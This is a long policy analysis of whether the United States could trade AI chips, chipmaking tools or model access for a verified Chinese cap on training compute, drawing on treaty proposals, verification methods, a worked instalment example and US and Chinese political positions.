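Tools are the most valuable offer and the hardest to use in an exchange. Suppose a production line can make 100,000 AI chips a year for ten years. Selling China 100,000 finished chips adds only that many to its stock, but selling it the line adds a million over the decade. The supplier has to decide on that sale before it knows whether China will keep to the cap.

The supplier would keep some influence, since the machines need parts and servicing. But engineers who have run a machine for several years may learn to repair it or to build something similar. Unlike chips, tools are also difficult to supply in instalments, because a production line with only a quarter of its machines produces nothing.

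*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that reflects this difference. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, as long as the chips were tracked, but the United States and China would both have to agree to any sale of chipmaking tools. The commentary explains that chips usually last only a few years, whereas a factory can supply a country for much longer. The worst case would be a country that joined, built up a chip industry with other members' help and then left.

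Nuclear exporters have the same problem with enrichment plants. But it also makes tools attractive to China, because a country with its own factories can accept a limit without worrying that deliveries will stop.

### Models through an interface, or the weights

American models would benefit China without counting towards a compute cap. A Chinese company could use a model through an interface, sending questions to an American data centre and receiving answers computed on the supplier's chips. If it had the weights, it would run the model on its own chips and could train it further for its own purposes. A cap would still limit how many people it could serve this way, so weights are worth more to a country with plenty of chips.

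The gain from being offered a model depends on how far ahead it is of the models already available. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's best models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones, so last year's American model would be no better than what Chinese companies already have. Many of those companies also publish their weights for anyone to use. An offer of models would be tempting only if it included the newest ones, or if the gap became much wider.

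Belfield describes both methods for a model that the United States and its allies might build together. Members could use it through a central interface, which would make theft and misuse less likely. Or the project could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country, which would give faster responses and more freedom to adapt the model. Belfield compares this second method to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. Inspectors would have to make sure that the licence holders did not copy the weights or train the model to do something dangerous.

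The comparison is imperfect because a power station uses up its fuel and has to order more, but using a model does not use up its weights. The supplier can only refuse to send the next version. Because of the risk of espionage, Belfield doesn't suggest sharing with China on either basis.

Access to models could indirectly weaken a cap on compute. A strong model can write software and help with experiments, so it might help Chinese researchers find methods that need less compute. Companies can also train their own models on another model's answers, which is much cheaper than starting from scratch. They would keep those answers even after losing access to the model.

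### How Washington cut off two models in June 2026

Access through an interface can end suddenly, as it did when the US order on foreign users led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for everyone. The US government later lifted the order.

Nobody had to recover a shipment or inspect a warehouse. If foreign customers had held the weights, the order could have stopped new copies but not the ones they were already running. This kind of access is also easy to restore, so a supplier could suspend it while inspectors investigated a suspected breach and resume it if they found none.

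But customers in allied countries lost the models along with everyone else, although the order was not a penalty for anything they had done. If China had agreed to a compute cap in return for using those models, it would have lost access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct, while the cap still applied. An agreement could address this by requiring notice before access is withdrawn, or by relaxing the cap until access is restored.

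American users lost access too, which might make Washington more reluctant to do it again. Foreign users would lose that protection once companies could reliably identify them and cut off only them.

### Belfield's agreement on chips

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement borrows its structure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept inspection. It would work in stages:

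1. Each government regulates its largest training runs, starting at about 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Developers would have to give notice, assess the risks and let outsiders test the models.
2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectors' agency, sets common standards and checks that governments apply them.
3. Countries that make advanced chips or the equipment for them agree not to export large quantities of the chips to any country that fails the agency's checks. A country that later meets the standards can start buying.

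The exchange would depend on chip tracking. The registry could begin with reports from six companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips. Auditors would check samples of chips and hold the last registered owner responsible for any that went missing. Later chips could confirm their location by replying to a coded message from a server. The server would time the reply, which would arrive a few microseconds late if the chip were further away than its owner claimed.

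If China joined, it would have to regulate its largest training runs and avoid any that were too risky. In return, its companies could buy the best chips in large numbers. The agency would check China's rules and the chip registry. The agreement would not cap China's total compute and would probably increase it, though governments could add a cap to the standards that buyers have to meet.

Belfield does not expect China to join the agency, because of its rivalry with the United States, its resentment of the export controls and fears of espionage. He thinks the members would more likely be American allies. He responds to the charge that the agreement would be hostile to China by arguing that the existing controls cut off all its access to advanced chips, whereas his plan would at least offer a way to regain it.

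That argument was stronger in 2024. The United States has since offered China the H200 without asking for any limit on compute, so the agreement could now promise only chips better than the H200. Belfield also judged that smuggling was relatively small and that China was years, if not decades, from making its own supply. Epoch AI has since estimated that smuggled chips make up a large share of China's compute. If Chinese chipmakers grow as fast as UBS expects, the threat to withhold chips will become much weaker before an international agency could be operating.

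### The proposal to halt the race to superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and their two co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft is far stricter than Belfield's, and it treats the United States and China as equals. Its main limits are on the arithmetic operations used to train a model:

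- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Any training run above 10²² operations needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared data centre that inspectors can visit.

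The last two limits reinforce each other. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared group of chips could therefore train a modest model, but could train a forbidden one only very slowly.

China would give up a lot. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, three times the proposed maximum. Chinese researchers would also have to stop work on better training methods. The draft includes this ban because the operations needed to reach a given level of ability have been falling by about two-thirds a year. After three more years at that rate, a training run at the limit could match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today, which is more than OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4.

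China's main gain would be that American companies would have to stop too. China would also share control of the agreement, because an executive council of the two countries would decide by consensus. Chinese companies could buy AI chips from other members with approval presumed, which would in effect end American export controls on chips, but not on tools. They could also keep using existing models and chips. Under the draft, China would not be guaranteed access to American models, because members could access a model they had not trained only if its owner agreed.

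Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to move its larger groups of chips into declared data centres and hand over a list of them. It would then update the list at least every 90 days. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of a data centre's reported work. If they could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

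The draft is weaker on suspected secret sites. A short-notice inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory. Each government would then have to rely on its intelligence services and, as a last resort, on force. The draft would allow members to sabotage or bomb a data centre that was breaking the rules, after trying sanctions and diplomacy. Neither government seems likely to sign such a clause soon, and the draft itself says the political will does not exist.

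A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or destroy its larger groups of chips and its chipmaking tools. It could then no longer count on keeping chips supplied over several years. But a government determined to leave might refuse, as the draft acknowledges by citing North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft mentions stronger options, such as placing chips in third countries or fitting them with switches that would let either government shut down the other's chips.

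### Older models in return for monitoring the United States

Scher and Thiergart end their study of verification with three scenarios, one of which includes a form of benefit sharing. In that scenario, an American company working with its government builds an AI system in early 2026 that can do almost all the work people do remotely. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the system will rapidly improve itself, and threatens war unless American development slows down. The two governments agree that China may verify the slowdown.

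This reverses the usual arrangement, because both the limit and the inspections fall mainly on the United States. China has too few chips to need much monitoring, and its main contribution is to withdraw its threat. It might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

Early 2026 passed without such a system or threat, and Scher and Thiergart present the story as plausible rather than as their main prediction. The story covers benefit sharing in half a sentence, with no amount or timetable. The same vagueness made it hard to tell whether rich countries had kept their promises under the climate convention.

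The value of older models would depend on the size of the US lead. In the story, the United States is so far ahead that even its previous generation might be better than anything in China. With a six-month lead, it probably would not be. The form of supply also matters. China would keep any model weights it received, whatever happened to the agreement, whereas the United States could cut off access through an interface on the day China threw out the inspectors.

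### A quarterly exchange of chips for a cap

Unlike the Montreal Protocol's fund, none of the three designs rewards restraint in instalments. But the superintelligence draft already requires a new list of chips every 90 days, and a delivery could follow each list.

All the numbers in this example are invented, and all the chips are in H100-equivalents. China starts the year with 5 million. Without an agreement, it would add 300,000 Chinese-made chips each quarter and have 5.9 million after three quarters. Under the agreement, each quarter works as follows:

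1. China installs only 100,000 Chinese-made chips, 200,000 fewer than it otherwise would.
2. It declares how many chips it has and where they are, and inspectors check the declaration.
3. If the declaration is accurate, the United States allows the sale of 150,000 American chips.

China's stock grows by 250,000 a quarter instead of 300,000. It accepts the slower growth because the American chips have more memory and better software, which H100-equivalents don't measure. The table shows where China would stand at the end of the third quarter if one side broke the agreement during it.

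| What happens in the third quarter | China's stock | Compared with no agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides comply | 5.75 million | 150,000 fewer |
| The United States withholds the delivery | 5.60 million | 300,000 fewer |
| China installs all 300,000 of its own chips, and inspectors notice | 5.80 million | 100,000 fewer |
| China installs all 300,000, and inspectors do not notice | 5.95 million | 50,000 more |

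If the United States defaults, China loses one delivery of 150,000 chips, in addition to the compute it gave up by holding back its own chips. It can install more of its own chips from the next quarter, but it cannot make the locations of its data centres secret again. If China defaults, the United States cannot recover the 300,000 chips from the first two deliveries, but it has been paid for them and they will become outdated. By then China has held back 400,000 of its own chips, so it has less compute than it would have had without the agreement, provided that the inspections are effective.

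The instalments keep these losses small. If the United States had sold all 600,000 chips in the first quarter and China had then cheated in the third, China would have 6.1 million chips, 200,000 more than without any agreement. If the United States had promised to deliver everything at the end of the year and backed out in the third quarter, China would have 5.3 million, 600,000 fewer than without an agreement.

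Belfield describes chips that stop working unless an electronic permit is regularly renewed. With this off switch, the United States could respond to Chinese cheating by disabling the 300,000 chips it had already delivered. But it could also disable them after China had complied, leaving China with 5.3 million chips, the same number as if it had held back for three quarters and never received a delivery. The switch therefore protects the supplier but makes the recipient's position much riskier, unless a third party controls it or each side can switch off some of the other's chips.

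In the third quarter, inspectors would have to notice 200,000 extra Chinese-made chips. If China spread them over 40 sites of 5,000 each, satellites and electricity records might not reveal them. Counting chips as they left the factories would be easier, because Scher and Thiergart put the number of plants needed for AI chips at fewer than 20 worldwide. Inspectors would therefore have to watch Chinese chip factories as well as data centres, and China might find that harder to accept than visits to buildings full of imported hardware.

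Chips that measured and reported their own use would make the checks less intrusive, but Ansari finds that the devices a treaty would need most are also the least developed. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they are for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software could tamper with them. Ansari cites estimates that better built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so even if work began now, they would not be common until the early 2030s. Until then, China could receive chips in return for a cap only by letting foreign inspectors in every quarter.

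## Would Beijing tie limits on compute to access, and would Washington agree?

Exchanging chips for a cap on compute each quarter would limit what either side could lose. But the exchange could begin only if China wanted the chips enough to accept the cap and the United States was willing to sell them on those terms. Neither government has publicly proposed such a bargain, so the best evidence of whether they would agree to one is what each has said and done about chips, AI safety and arms control.

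### Why China might make access its price

Chinese developers have complained for years that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers used up most of his team's resources, while American rivals could devote a great deal of compute to research.

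Domestic supply is too small to end China's shortage of AI chips soon. Huawei will reportedly make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which would provide less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity that its American competitors will produce, according to Bresnick's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* (2026). Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, considers the shortage the greatest threat to Beijing's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

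Beijing joined the Montreal Protocol only after members had promised money and technology. Giving up CFCs was much easier than giving up compute would be, but American chips would also be worth far more to China than the ozone fund's grants were.

It is also becoming harder for China to do without a deal. Chinese companies could rent American chips in South-east Asia without promising anything in return, but the November rule threatens that supply. If Washington enforces the rule and also reduces smuggling, an agreement may become China's only way to get large numbers of the best chips.

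McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing sees talks on AI safety as a way to obtain the technology it needs to catch up. He led US-China AI policy at President Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank. His main evidence is the Geneva meeting of 2024, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. But those complaints don't show that Beijing would give anything up to end the controls.

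### Why China might refuse a cap at any price

In April 2025 President Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China should rely on itself in AI and concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software. Bresnick reports that Chinese officials have since told data centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half their tools from domestic suppliers.

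Meanwhile, Chinese companies buy or rent whatever American chips they can get. Bresnick compares this to an investment portfolio, with foreign chips keeping the companies competitive while domestic factories catch up. He expects Beijing to keep subsidising its own chipmakers even when Washington relaxes the rules, because Beijing knows that Washington could cut off the supply at any time.

A compute cap would interfere with that plan. If it counted every chip, each American chip that China imported would leave less room for a Chinese one. Huawei would lose orders and the experience gained from filling them, and China would rely more on American chips, so a change of policy in Washington would do more damage than it would today. Beijing might therefore refuse even a generous offer.

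China's leaders may also distrust arms control in general. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe it as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think that concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI the same way.

China's record is more mixed than this suggests. In 1996 it signed the treaty banning nuclear tests after carrying out 45, even though the United States had carried out more than 1,000 and so had far more test data. The ban was easier to accept because China had just completed a series of tests. American officials have since accused it of testing in secret, which it denies.

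China has refused to negotiate over the number of its warheads. In July 2020 Fu Cong, who headed the foreign ministry's arms control department, said China would join talks the next day if the United States came down to China's level, but he did not expect that to happen. The same objection would apply to a compute cap that froze both countries at their present totals, because the United States would keep several times as much compute as China.

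### A simple test of whether a deal pays

China's answer would depend on how much it values access, how far it trusts the supplier and how much growth it would give up. Let A be the value of the access that China would gain, q the chance that the United States withdraws it, and G the value of the growth in compute that China would forgo. China gains from a deal when:

(1 − q) × A > G

The term 1 − q is the chance that access continues, so the left-hand side is the value of access after allowing for the risk of losing it. Suppose A is 10, q is 0.4 and G is 5. Access is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is more than 5, so the deal is worth accepting. If better Chinese chips reduce A to 8, access is worth only 4.8 and the deal is no longer worth accepting.

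The table keeps G at 5 and changes the other two numbers. All of them are invented.

| Situation | A | q | (1 − q) × A | Does the deal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.4 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Better Chinese chips | 8 | 0.4 | 4.8 | No |
| Better Chinese chips and a more reliable supplier | 8 | 0.3 | 5.6 | Yes |
| Tighter US controls | 12 | 0.4 | 7.2 | Yes |
| Tighter US controls and more Chinese distrust | 12 | 0.6 | 4.8 | No |

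A measures only what China would gain beyond what it can already get, so tighter controls raise A. If Chinese companies can rent or smuggle the same chips, a promise to sell them is worth little. Offering chips without conditions, as with the H200, also lowers A.

The highest risk of withdrawal that China could accept is 1 − G/A, which is 50 per cent when A is 10 but only 37.5 per cent when A is 8. As Chinese chips improve, A falls, so Washington would have to be more trustworthy to obtain the same cap. Better Chinese chips would probably also raise G, because the cap would restrict more valuable production. Delay makes a deal harder unless demand for compute grows faster than China's ability to make chips.

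### What the test leaves out

A cap that also bound the United States might be valuable to China in itself. If V is that value, China gains from the deal when (1 − q) × A + V is greater than G. In the case where better Chinese chips made the deal unattractive, a V of 0.3 would reverse the result, since 4.8 + 0.3 is 5.1 and G is 5. If V were above 5, China would gain from the deal without receiving any chips.

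V could be large if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a serious danger to their security. It could also be negative, because a cap that froze the American lead might leave China worse off than continued competition. China would also have to believe that the United States was complying, which would mean inspecting American data centres.

The test also assumes that China gives up all of G even if it loses access early. Suppose instead that the cap lapses when deliveries stop, and that gains and losses build up steadily. If deliveries stop halfway through, China has received half of A and given up half of G, or 5 and 2.5 in the starting case. Ending the deal early reduces both in the same proportion, so the deal benefits China as long as A exceeds G, however unreliable the supplier is.

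In practice China could not recover everything. Huawei would have lost orders, and American officials would still know where the declared data centres were. These permanent losses make an unreliable supplier dangerous. An agreement could reduce the danger by letting China keep its own chip factories running, perhaps by allowing them to export what they could not sell at home.

Beijing could also reasonably refuse a deal that was favorable on average, because Washington would be most likely to withdraw access during a crisis over Taiwan, when China might need the compute most. Chinese companies have different interests, since imported chips would help Alibaba but reduce Huawei's sales.

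### What Chinese specialists say

The Fudan University researchers who see the chip controls as a test of sincerity do not treat chips as something to exchange for a limit on compute. On this view, Washington should ease the controls first and expect better cooperation on safety afterwards. A government that thinks the controls are unjust will resent having to make concessions to get them removed, much as developing countries resented conditions on climate finance that they believed rich countries owed them.

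Washington's best reply is that the controls have a security purpose. Researchers at Bresnick's centre examined thousands of published Chinese military procurement documents and found requests for AI that could help with command, targeting and drone swarms. DeepSeek's models, which the company trains on American hardware, appear repeatedly. Bresnick accepts that some military uses, such as recognising objects in images, do not always need advanced chips. The controls also restrict much harmless civilian work, so the Chinese complaint has some merit.

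Some senior Chinese scientists have called for limits on AI as a safety measure, not as part of a bargain over chips. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University joined Yoshua Bengio and other foreign researchers at a meeting in Beijing. The group called on governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability, and said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Registration would not cap training runs, but inspectors would need similar information to enforce a cap.

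Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, found similar concerns when he visited China early in 2026. He told The Wire China that in about 30 conversations over eight days, with academics and with companies such as Huawei, people raised AI safety without being prompted. The head of one company was unsure how much longer it could keep publishing its model weights. But the translator of Mallaby's book warned him that this was a conversation among an elite, and that the Communist Party was hardly willing to do anything but accelerate.

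The translator's warning is consistent with Beijing's rejection of American companies' calls for a slowdown. But the government adviser Gao Wen accepted restrictions on systems that rewrite their own goals, so Beijing might accept rules on particular dangers long before it accepted a ceiling on compute. Scientists such as Yao could help justify a ceiling if the leadership wanted one, but they cannot impose one.

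### Should Washington offer chips at all?

American specialists disagree about whether chip controls help or hinder an agreement. McGuire wants to confine talks to safety while the United States runs a "maximum pressure" campaign to stop China from buying, renting or smuggling American chips, or making its own with American tools. He estimates that this could extend the American lead from eight months to 18–24 months. He expects that Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to welcome even modest limits on it, and would comply for fear that the United States would catch them cheating.

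McGuire is thus trying to raise V, the value to China of limits on the United States, and does not propose offering access in return for Chinese limits. But a wider lead would give Washington less reason to accept limits on itself. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when Soviet forces had roughly caught up.

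McGuire can cite the partial test ban of 1963, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while the United States was still well ahead in nuclear arms. But he attributes that treaty to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis, and he thinks waiting for a similar crisis over AI would be too dangerous. He also says nobody could verify an AI agreement with China today, so his plan depends on American AI becoming good enough to detect cheating.

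Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, thinks that pressure damages the talks. He was responding to a policy memo in which Anthropic supported tighter controls and argued that if Chinese models caught up, developers in both countries would rush to release products with less testing, and both governments would hesitate to regulate. Domino Theory reports that Triolo said publicly describing China's progress as dependent on loopholes and illicit copying would make technical dialogue "harder, not easier".

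In November, Washington issued its rule on remote access, and three days later Xi still met Trump and spoke about keeping AI under human control, which is partial evidence against his view. However, China gives up much less by making a general statement about human control than by letting foreigners inspect its data centres. Tighter controls may not stop the talks but may still make Beijing less willing to accept demanding terms. The last row of the table covers this case, in which distrust cancels the extra value that tighter controls give to access.

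Mallaby supported the controls when they were new but no longer thinks they achieve much, since China is only about six months behind. He would not give them up unilaterally, but says loosening them "would be a trade worth considering" if it helped to secure an agreement on AI safety. Under such an agreement, both governments would review the most capable models before release and keep their weights private, so that criminals and terrorists could not download them. He thinks other countries would have to follow because none has an AI industry independent of both American and Chinese technology.

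McGuire answers that the controls get more punishing over time, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026), a podcast episode in which the two men debated. He cites speculation that DeepSeek's successful model of early 2025 cost about $500 million in total, which a state-backed effort could afford. Each new generation of models needs more chips, so staying six months behind will become increasingly expensive. American companies are short of chips too, so some of the chips sold to China would otherwise have gone to them.

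Beijing may also restrict dangerous models without being offered chips in return, as the export controls it drafted in October suggest. Washington could then be granting access to chips in exchange for restrictions Beijing would have imposed anyway, just as Europeans paid for Chinese wind farms that developers would have built without carbon credits. Mallaby anticipated part of this objection. He thinks China might restrict a dangerous model at home but still allow copies to spread abroad, and that only an agreement would prevent this.

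His proposal also does not require a compute cap. China could review every model before release while doubling its stock of chips. Washington would then give up its main means of slowing China in return for a promise that limits what developers release but not how much they train. This might be a good deal for someone who fears terrorists more than the Chinese government, but it would be a poor one for someone who wants both countries to slow down.

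Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think-tank, wants Washington to reject any deal that exchanges "chips for safety". In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he recommends that the two governments discuss how to test models for extreme risks without revealing sensitive methods. He notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for such risks, with results that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described as similar to his company's. This supports his position, because a government that already worries about a danger has its own reasons to test for it, and offering chips might teach Beijing to withhold safety measures until it was rewarded for them. But self-interest alone would lead China to adopt only measures that burden it little. Testing a model takes few resources, whereas a compute cap would slow the whole industry,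 so a country would be unlikely to accept a cap without getting something in return.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) go further than Singer and argue that the talks should not be a negotiation. Each government would explain how it assesses and reduces particular risks, and would act for its own reasons. Their model is the two governments' 2024 statement that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which neither made in exchange for anything. They reject letting China buy more powerful chips in return for restraining its open-source models. They also say the safety talks should not be used to hold back Chinese AI, a condition Beijing would appreciate.

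Keeping chips and safety apart is harder than this suggests, because Bessent is responsible for both subjects and China has already seen Washington negotiate over export controls. After trade talks in the autumn of 2025, the United States suspended its "Affiliates Rule" for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The rule had extended American restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on certain blacklists. MacCarthy and Schonander allow for further dialogue on export controls in a separate forum, so their objection to mixing the subjects would not rule out a later agreement on chips. But their approach cannot produce a limit that each side would accept only if the other did too, and a compute cap is almost certainly such a limit.

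### Could Washington keep its promise?

China would judge the risk of American withdrawal partly from how the United States has treated other governments. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, and international inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions. The 1994 agreement with North Korea is a less clear case because North Korea had cheated, but it also showed how Congress could delay deliveries that a president had promised.

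The November rule gives China a more direct reason for concern. A foreign data centre that already owns American chips may need permission if it later starts providing a large amount of compute to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Buying chips lawfully therefore does not guarantee that the buyer can use them freely, and officials could refuse a licence even if the customer had done nothing wrong.

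The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had pressed Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. If a court struck down the rule because BIS lacked those powers, Chinese companies could rent the chips again without promising anything, and Washington would have less to offer.

The cabinet is also divided over the policy. BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, but its announcement attributed the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called this distancing unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also disagreed publicly over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent said his department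 and several others had wanted for months to blacklist the company. Trump said Lutnick might have delayed the decision to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

The disagreement matters for any bargain because Bessent leads the talks with China, while Lutnick's department issues export licences. A Chinese negotiator could not be sure that a promise from one would bind the other. The disagreement also suggests that officials have not settled whether they are using the controls to win concessions, slow China down or keep relations calm.

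Trump has said China may eventually get better chips, but he has not asked for a limit in return. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reported that he told Fox News in Shenzhen he would allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips "in two years or three years", because by then the company would have something newer. He added "if I were here", and his term ends in January 2029. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026) reported that on 3 December he said China should not receive the technology in those two chips.

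The two remarks are consistent if Trump means to sell China only what American companies no longer want. That policy might bring Nvidia some income, but it would not persuade Beijing to accept a cap. Chinese companies would be buying chips four or five years after their release. If they expected to get the chips anyway, they would have no reason to give up anything in exchange.

Congress may soon take the decision out of his hands. House and Senate leaders have agreed to add three bills on chips to the annual defence package, and the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The package has passed every year for half a century, but the bills are not yet law. Each would affect a possible bargain differently:

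- The latest version of the AI Overwatch Act would stop Chinese companies from buying or renting the most advanced chips, with no expiry date, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report. A president could then no longer offer them without going back to Congress.
- The Match Act would compel US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). This would remove the tools that Beijing may want most.
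- The Chip Security Act would crack down on smuggling. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, wants exported chips tagged to show which country they go to, and such tags could also help inspectors to check a cap.

The November elections are unlikely to soften this position. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, strongly supports the chip provisions in the Senate's version, as do many Republicans. The Trump administration had given lawmakers technical advice but had not endorsed the bills by mid-November, according to The Korea Times.

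A law banning sales would make the ban harder to trade away, but Congress could also use a law to make a promise of access harder to break. If it allowed sales to any country that accepted a verified compute cap, the next president could not cancel the arrangement simply by refusing licences. Published accounts of the three bills mention no such exception. A treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of senators, including at least 11 Republicans even if every Democrat voted for it.

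Negotiators may also run out of time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) predicts that the process will take at least one to two years and produce a mix of technical and political channels rather than a single treaty. In both countries, the officials who know how to test models are usually not the ones with the authority to make commitments. Washington replaces much of its leadership every four years, and the contacts made in Geneva did not survive the last change of president. An agreement reached in 2028 would depend on a new administration within months.

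Washington may find it easier to limit American AI than to supply China with chips. Members of both parties support rules for the most advanced AI models, and some would ban superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any such laws uncertain. But if Congress did restrict American developers, Beijing would have a reason to consider limits of its own that did not depend on continued American chip sales.
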